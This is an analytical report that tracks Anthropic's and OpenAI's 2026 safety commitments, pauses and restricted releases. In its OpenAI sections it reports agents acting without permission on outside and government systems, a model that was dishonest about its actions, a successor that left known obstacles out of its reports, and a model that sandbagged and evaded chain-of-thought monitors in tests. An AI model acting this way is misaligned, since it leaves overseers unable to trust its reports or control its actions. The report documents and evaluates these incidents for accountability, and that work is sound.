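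The two specialists, who are broadly sympathetic to the new policy, were relatively calm partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Their judgement suggests that the promise was less reliable before February 2026 than its wording implied.

Other people had taken the promise at face value, and some lost trust in Anthropic when the company dropped it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described the main change as a move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. The escape clause supports the word "implied", since it had made every protection conditional on what competitors did. Anthropic had also always said it would revise the policy as it learned more.

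The company's earlier wording suggests otherwise. It had used the phrases "commitment to pause" and "public commitment not to train or deploy", and had stressed that it was acting unilaterally. Even version 3.0 states that the previous policy committed Anthropic to making its own models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers" did so, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 footnote. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

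Both sides are partly right. The promise was real, but Anthropic could revise it at any time and, from October 2024, could set it aside if a less careful competitor was about to pass a threshold. These limits were public, but Anthropic publicized the promise much more than the limits and benefited from the reputation it brought.

### Later versions and the threshold declared in November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Some readers had taken version 3.0 to mean that the company would pause only in the two situations listed in the appendix. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could also pause at other times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy does not require it. This statement describes the company's attitude, so no outsider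 could show that Anthropic had failed to follow it.

Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, narrowed Anthropic's February promise to show the unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic now guarantees them to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly redacted version. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December.

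Anthropic has kept its new commitments so far. It launched its planned security research projects by April. It finished another Roadmap goal, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It published its first Risk Report in February and another, *Risk Report* (2026), in August.

The AI R&D threshold has been harder to handle. Since version 3.4, Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would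 grow about 81-fold at the doubled rate.

In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

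On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it was uncertain about this.

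This gives some support to Anthropic's argument about incentives. Once the company could make a declaration without risking a halt to its work, it made one based on a forecast rather than proof. But METR's review had appeared five days earlier and may have made it awkward for Anthropic to say nothing. METR also could not publish some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

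Version 2.2 required security against theft by states for any model that crossed the similar AI R&D-5 threshold. Anthropic had promised not to train or release such a model without that security or an adequate temporary substitute. The rule concerned what a particular model could do, so a forecast about future models might not have triggered it yet. But it also required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold if the company could not show otherwise, and Anthropic was uncertain about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic postponed its next training run partly to secure its weights, which suggests that its security was not yet as strong as it wanted. The old promise would probably have begun to restrict the company around the end of 2026.

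### The code for each promise

A single code for the whole policy would hide differences between its parts. This record excludes rules about testing schedules and reports because they do not delay or restrict releases.

| Promise | What happened | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Release models that may cross CBRN-3 only with ASL-3 protections | Anthropic had them in place for Claude Opus 4 and has kept them since | Kept |
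| Include most insiders among the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Anthropic excluded two groups on 14 May 2025 | Withdrawn |
| Stop training and releasing models if protections fall behind | Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026 | Withdrawn |
| Delay if clearly in the lead, or if all close competitors have stronger protections | Neither situation is known to have arisen | Untested |

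ASL-3 is coded as **kept**, although Anthropic judged its own protections and had just made the security standard easier to meet. A stricter reader could disagree, but that change, made on 14 May, should not count against the whole promise, because the deployment standard, which addressed the larger danger, did not change.

The promise to pause, which stood for two years and five months, is coded **withdrawn** because Anthropic removed it while the highest thresholds were getting closer. There is a case for "untested", since no model is known to have needed stronger protections than it had during that time, but that code is for promises whose time to apply never came. The escape clause does not change the result, because Anthropic never invoked it and openly using it would also have counted as a withdrawal under this record's rules.

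## OpenAI's training pauses and cancelled release in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but OpenAI still had a similar promise in its frontier safety framework. In August OpenAI had to decide what that promise meant for Astra, an upcoming model. By the end of November it had paused training twice, delayed one model and cancelled another. Altman wrote in August that AI companies would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

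### What the framework requires at each threshold

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which for OpenAI means an event that kills or badly injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

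Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a model at the Critical threshold opens a new route. Cybersecurity was the one that mattered for Astra:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI promised |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful security flaws | Security controls during development, protection against misuse before release, and protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company |
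| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Protections during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard |

In April 2025 OpenAI had not written a Critical standard for any of the three abilities. On paper this made the promise stronger, because development would have to stop by default. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the second version, concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities.

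OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these requirements. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decisions. Under the framework, OpenAI will choose how to measure how well each protection works and what score it has to reach.

The halt counts as voluntary under this record's rules. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where that goes beyond what the law requires.

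### The clause about rivals

The 2025 version added an escape clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on this clause.

The rest of the clause in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to confirm rigorously that the danger from rivals has changed before adjusting its requirements. OpenAI must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Neither the Carnegie Endowment's sample wording nor Anthropic's 2024 footnote included that last condition.

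However, rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions more easily through the Safety Advisory Group. When the group judges whether a model's protections are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider the risk that other companies' models already create, and the four conditions do not apply to that judgement. A careless release by another company could therefore make OpenAI's next model easier to approve without any public announcement.

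OpenAI did not mention the clause in its four posts about Astra in August and early September 2026, so there is no sign that the company used it.

### The sequence of events

The pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents took actions nobody had asked for on other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's, and on US government websites. Most of the training OpenAI paused was reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In this stage, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results.

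| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident in July | Paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and paused some internal work on the model |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
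| 1 September | Rated Astra as Critical and declared its protections sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 25 September | Paused training of its latest models |
| 28 September | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Reportedly resumed training |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

### Astra, from suspected danger to release

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that its Astra model had done too well in recent tests for the company to rule out Critical cyber capability. It said it would pause any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, monitor every use of the model as an agent, and have government agencies and AI safety organisations test its capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*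 (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until it had the right protections, as its framework required. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Code written by its models now had to run in more strongly isolated environments. Automated detectors monitored the models and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Some of Astra's training and testing already met the new requirements and continued,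 but a significant number of other tasks were still on hold.

Two weeks later, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical.

The same post said that Astra's protections were good enough for release. In a set of attempts to get round its restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.

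OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The Next Web (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got access first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT users. At the start, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI planned to extend this access to more people who defend computer systems, and conceded that the limits would hinder some legitimate work in the meantime.

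### Whether OpenAI met its own conditions for Astra

The framework set one condition for releasing a Critical model and another for continuing to develop it. OpenAI made a much better case that it had complied with the release condition.

Before release, the protections had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI published a good deal of evidence on this, some of it from outside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, includes evaluations of the model's alignment by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Under the framework, however, the decision to release the model belonged to OpenAI's leadership.

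*Path to Astra* also doesn't make clear how good the protections had to be. OpenAI gives the refusal rate, 91.5 percent, but not the rate it required. Astra resisted misuse better than GPT-5.6 Sol, a less dangerous model, but readers can't tell whether it resisted well enough for a Critical model. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to catch misuse and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts, which makes the remaining 8.5 percent less alarming.

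OpenAI's own tests also cast doubt on its monitors, which rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra was harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI said that these results came largely from tests in which the model was following instructions to evade, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules overall. The framework had already suggested that, for a model at High or Critical, the argument for the protections should hold up even if the model can undermine them, but only as a "potential response".

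Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain the limits of its alignment tests. It added that a lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in all settings. This caution applies to the test in which Astra never cheated.

The delay to Astra's release is coded as **kept**. OpenAI said it would strengthen its protections and testing before any release, and it published evidence that it had. It never said what result would have made it wait longer.

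Under the second condition, OpenAI had promised to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified protections that would meet a Critical standard. Instead, it paused only the work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest.

One defence OpenAI could offer is that Astra was only suspected of Critical ability until 1 September, and the protections were in place by the time OpenAI confirmed it. The framework requires extra protections for models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical, but it requires a halt only for models that have reached it. This defence is weak because OpenAI chooses when to make the rating. If the halt applies only after a formal rating, a developer can avoid it by putting the protections in place before making the rating.

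The better defence is that OpenAI had in effect written the missing standard. By 18 August it was applying its strictest security requirements to all work with Astra, and on 1 September it said that protections for a Critical model must cover both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. It is debatable whether this amounts to a standard. OpenAI had expected to add its approach to Critical models to the framework before it had such a model, but on 18 August it still described that revision as something it would do later. *Path to Astra* does not mention a revision.

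The promise to halt is coded as **lapsed**. Coding it as "breached" would require evidence that no Critical standard existed while the work went on, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's internal rules were detailed enough to count as one. A reader who thinks a standard must appear in the framework itself would choose "breached".

### The largest training run

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which would train future versions of Astra, "remains on hold". It said it would first do smaller-scale training and tests to check its protections and gather more evidence that its models were aligned. OpenAI restarted the run ten days later. It disclosed this on 1 September and said the new safety and security requirements had been in place before the restart. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

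OpenAI did not give a start date for this hold, but the hold lasted longer than the two-week pause. The public knew about it for only two weeks, and the run had been going for four days by the end of that time.

We know little about how OpenAI decided it had enough evidence. The alignment results it published in early September came from the Astra model it was about to sell. They are relevant because the run would train later versions of that model, but they can't show how those versions will behave after more training. OpenAI also restarted the run before it publicly rated Astra as Critical.

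This report codes the hold as **kept** because OpenAI itself reported the restart, described the new requirements, and published alignment evidence of roughly the kind it had said it wanted. But the condition, "more evidence," could mean almost any amount, and nobody outside the company is known to have checked whether the evidence was enough.

This report does not code the earlier two-week pause as kept or broken, because OpenAI did not promise it in advance. ABC News reported on 18 August that OpenAI "would pause" some training, but the company's post describes that pause in the past tense, and smaller-scale training had already resumed. Counting the pause as kept would also distort the record, since a company can choose to announce only the pauses it has completed.

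### The September pause

OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing the incidents on government websites. It would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also said it expected to have to pause again as the technology developed.

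Training reportedly resumed on 1 October, after a six-day pause. No regulator or other independent body is known to have judged that the condition was met, and OpenAI had not promised to ask one. The condition was that OpenAI itself be confident. Such a promise is nearly impossible to break, because a company that restarts training will presumably say it is confident.

The part about additional safeguards is easier to check in principle, because OpenAI could have listed what it added between 25 September and 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published seven weeks after the restart, covers isolated research environments, alignment tests before internal use, and close monitoring. OpenAI had already described all of these by early September, so they do not show what the second pause achieved.

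This pause is coded **lapsed** because OpenAI is not known to have shown that it added the safeguards. It may well have added some. Six days is enough time to fix a particular weakness or tighten permissions, but not to do much research on why the agents behaved as they did.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On 28 September, during the training pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was sometimes dishonest about its actions and acted without permission. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

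The published evidence is indirect, because OpenAI mostly compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the one it had released in September. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The safety comparisons in the overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also use GPT-6 Astra as the baseline.

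According to the main findings quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those in which it worked as an agent. This is modestly encouraging about the second fault, acting without permission. OpenAI was willing to sell GPT-6 Astra but not the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which presumably behaved worse, so a replacement that matches GPT-6 Astra would be an improvement.

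The honesty results are less reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over a similar fault. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra was, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't establish this.

Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents, was more sceptical still. GPT-6 Astra had already seemed badly aligned to him, so he saw little achievement in GPT-6.2 Astra matching it. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and it was better at evading monitors in some tests. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, an unchanged score is weaker evidence that it is well aligned. He therefore took the similar results as a sign that OpenAI was losing ground, though he credited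 the company for reporting the setbacks plainly.

Direct evidence would have to include the results for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says it publishes its findings with each frontier release, so cancelling a model also means the company does not have to publish its worst results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, does report tests of deception and respect for warnings, but for another model in the same series, GPT-6.1 Terra.

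This record codes the cancellation as **kept** because OpenAI had not released GPT-6.1 Astra by early December. For LLaMA and Imagen, it treats the release of a successor as the end of the hold, because those companies had mainly worried about what people could do with the technology, and the successors could do it better. It does not apply that rule here because OpenAI objected to the behaviour of one particular model, which further training can change. A stricter reader would code the hold as "lapsed" because it ended on 17 November without proof that the faults were gone.

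### What the holds cost

| Hold | Length | What was supposed to end it | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to developing a Critical model | Partial pauses only | A specified Critical standard | Lapsed |
| Release of Astra | 27 days | Stronger protections and testing | Kept |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models | Two weeks | Nothing announced in advance | None |
| Largest reinforcement learning run | More than two weeks; ended 28 August | More evidence of alignment, and tested protections | Kept |
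| Training of the latest models | Six days, by the reported restart | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | Lapsed |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent; a replacement came after 50 days | Nothing, since OpenAI cancelled it | Kept |

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards, part of the August measures, had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It also wrote that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored, which is a substantial and continuing demand on a company short of computing power. OpenAI did not say how much money or research time it had lost, so outsiders cannot check how much the pauses set it back against its rivals.

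The holds had little effect on OpenAI's products because they covered training and unreleased models, so OpenAI could still sell everything it already had. During the September pause it also added a new product, a set of always-on agents called dots that run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI added safety information about dots to Astra's system card on 29 September.

The pauses may also have served OpenAI's own interests. Constantin asked whether the August slowdown had come too late, given that OpenAI's containment had already failed. A company in that position has to repair its research environment whatever its safety policy requires, because another incident could harm its customers, its reputation and its own systems. KQED reported in September that lawmakers and technical experts were also pressing AI companies to slow down. These motives make the pauses weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do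 if a pause protected the public but didn't benefit the company, though they don't make the pauses less useful.

All of OpenAI's holds of known length were shorter than the roughly six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November. The halt set out in the framework could have lasted much longer, because it would have stopped all work on Astra until OpenAI had a Critical standard. OpenAI kept part of that work going throughout.

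## Anthropic's limited releases and delayed training run in 2026

Anthropic also held models back in 2026, even though in February it had dropped its promise to pause. In April it restricted its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that protect important software. In November it postponed training its next model. Between these two decisions, the US government made the company withdraw two models for almost three weeks.

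### Claude Mythos and the condition for wider release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, in early April but decided against a general release. In the model's system card, Anthropic gave the "large increase in capabilities" as its reason. The model programs so well that it can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Both attackers and defenders can use this skill, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first.

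The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits, so the limited release had a cost, though it could also charge them for using the model.

From the start, Anthropic made wider access conditional on building sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 2 June, when it admitted about 150 more organisations, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" against misuse of the model's hacking ability, but it did not specify how robust. It added that no developer it knew of, including itself, had built such safeguards yet.

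On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but has more safeguards. When a user asks for something risky in hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which isn't capable enough to carry it out. Anthropic set this filter cautiously and expected it to catch some legitimate requests too.

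| Date in 2026 | Who could use the Mythos models | What the public could use |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) | Weaker models only |
| 2 June | About 150 more, once they met Anthropic's security requirements | Weaker models only |
| 9 June | Existing users, with some safeguards lifted (Mythos 5) | Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Nobody could use Mythos 5, by government order | Fable 5 withdrawn by the same order |
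| 1 July | A set of US organisations (Mythos 5) | Fable 5 again |
| Early December | Security teams and life scientists whom Anthropic has vetted (Mythos 5.2) | Fable 5.2 |

#### A rival within a month

At the end of April, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). On the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). These differences are too small to show which model was better.

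GPT-5.5 was already generally available, as the security technologist Bruce Schneier noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). The institute measured what the model was able to do, but OpenAI gave only vetted users unrestricted access to its models' hacking abilities, so not every customer could necessarily use it to break into networks. Even so, defenders had a shorter head start than Anthropic had expected. As late as 2 June, the company predicted that many other developers would have comparable models in 6 to 12 months.

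Anthropic's partners used the time to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. However, Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become the bottleneck. An attacker with a similar model could still exploit any flaw that had not been repaired.

#### Whether Anthropic met its condition

The release on 9 June is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement a week earlier that it had yet to develop the safeguards. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to get round Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). So the safeguards were presumably almost finished when Anthropic made the earlier statement.

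No tester found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic thought somebody would probably find one eventually and relied on monitoring to catch attacks that got through. It argued that the safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. OpenAI had made much the same argument for the last stage of GPT-2's release.

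The hold on general release lasted about two months and is coded as **kept**. Fable 5's release counts as the end of the hold because it gave the public a stronger model from the same line, and the same rule was applied to Imagen 2 and Llama 2. Anthropic had added the kind of protection it had set as its condition, and outsiders had tested it before the launch. A stricter reader could code the hold as "lapsed", since Anthropic never defined "sufficient" and judged for itself whether the protection was sufficient.

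### The government's orders and requests

Three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic believed that officials thought someone had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company reviewed a demonstration and said it had exposed only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It obeyed the order but objected that applying this standard across the industry would practically stop releases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

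The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

Neither case counts as voluntary. Anthropic complied but wanted to keep selling Fable 5 and said so, so coding its case as "kept" would credit the company with 19 days of restraint it had argued against. OpenAI received only a request, but this record treats requests like orders. At about the same time, the government's treatment of Anthropic's models was showing what it could do to a developer whose release worried it.

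The order also makes the limits on Mythos harder to assess. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations, with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It has since opened the Mythos models to more users through two programmes, to which security teams and life scientists can apply. Anthropic still cites the danger of misuse as its own reason for vetting applicants, so the restriction on Mythos is coded as **open**. Outsiders can't tell how far the company could relax it without the government's consent.

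### Amodei's case for going slower

Amodei set out the reasoning behind the November delay in two essays. He wrote the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. He warned that a more capable group of agents with the same faults might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also worried about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models helps build a better one. He thought this had drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer.

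Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents, so studying them would have revealed little about how a dangerous model behaves. By 2026, he argued, researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

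He proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Johnson reported that by the end of November, evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture were working inside the company.

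In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit recursive self-improvement and slow development at the frontier. He again rejected a complete halt, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He described Anthropic's own measures as first steps that the company hoped to formalise over time.

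### What Anthropic promised on 30 November

Anthropic had paused both training and releases, so news reports disagreed about which it had paused. Amodei described the two pauses separately, giving a different reason and end point for each.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" to improve security and alignment first, according to a paragraph reproduced in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision.

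The pause in releases is undated. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found too weak for more capable models. Eadicicco was therefore right to report a pause in releases, and Ortutay was also right to report a delay in training. Johnson confused the two, writing that the release delay gave researchers six more weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also confused them, describing the postponed training as a pause in the model's release.

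| Measure | What would end it | Code |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining of the next model | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress | Open |
| No general release of new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers | Open |
| Limited use of one frontier model inside Anthropic | Further testing and stronger monitoring and controls | None |
| A wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | 14 days after its training | Untested |

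The release pause is coded as **open** because Amodei described the classifier improvement as still to come. It will be hard to judge whether Anthropic keeps this commitment, since he named no model and set no score the classifiers must reach. If Anthropic releases a new frontier model to the public, it should at least publish test results showing the classifiers have improved.

The limit on internal use is not coded because Amodei described it in the past tense and Anthropic had not promised it in advance. OpenAI had not promised its two-week summer pause in advance either.

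#### The 14-day wait

After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei described the rule as experimental. He had suggested 60 to 90 days for the industry, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

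Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used an existing model of how AI might speed up its own development to estimate the effect of waiting periods. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on a speculative forecast, but researchers could keep using the previous model under any such rule. Even a 126-day delay would be much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

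The rule is coded as **untested** because Anthropic is not known to have finished training such a model since the announcement. Outsiders would struggle to check whether Anthropic follows it, because they can't see which model its researchers use from day to day and Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. The evaluators inside the company are much better placed to do so.

### How costly the training delay is

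Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. Such a delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead over a US rival three months behind, and between about an eighth and a quarter of its lead over a Chinese developer 6 to 12 months behind.

These figures assume that Anthropic's rivals do not slow down. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic's delay may only have cancelled out a gain it had just made.

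The figures also depend on the assumption that postponing pretraining postpones everything else. Another commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on the later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Amodei's promise does not prevent this. Those later stages also require staff and computing power, so a gap between pretraining runs need not leave either idle. Outsiders would need to know Anthropic's original schedule to tell how much the delay changed.

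Earlier in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to Ortutay. At that pace, losing six weeks of work means losing as much progress as Anthropic made in twelve weeks in late 2025. But even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would advance as far in the next half-year, including the stop, as it would have in about nine months at the old speed. The delay could therefore matter a good deal in the competition between companies and still do little to slow AI development.

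Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, at $106.45, after dipping below their initial price of $83 the week before. The rise may have had other causes, as Nolan reported rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts doubted. One day's trading in shares that had been on the market for less than two weeks is weak evidence about the cost of a delay, but it suggests that announcing one need not hurt a listed company, which makes the announcement look like less of a sacrifice.

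The change in staffing may slow Anthropic's model development more than the six-week delay. According to Nolan, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. They came from the teams that build its models, and many could have spent the coming year making Claude more capable. Anthropic also reported that the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

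#### Supporters and critics

RogerDearnaley saw the delay and the transfers as consistent with Anthropic's stated strategy of asking all developers to slow down while refusing to stop alone. On that reading, the company's willingness to delay depends on how close its rivals are.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), published the day before the announcement, criticised this approach. It argues that Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for alignment research, but that this lead will probably be less than a month by then. If that estimate is right, a six-week delay at that point would put Anthropic behind unless it cut the delay short.

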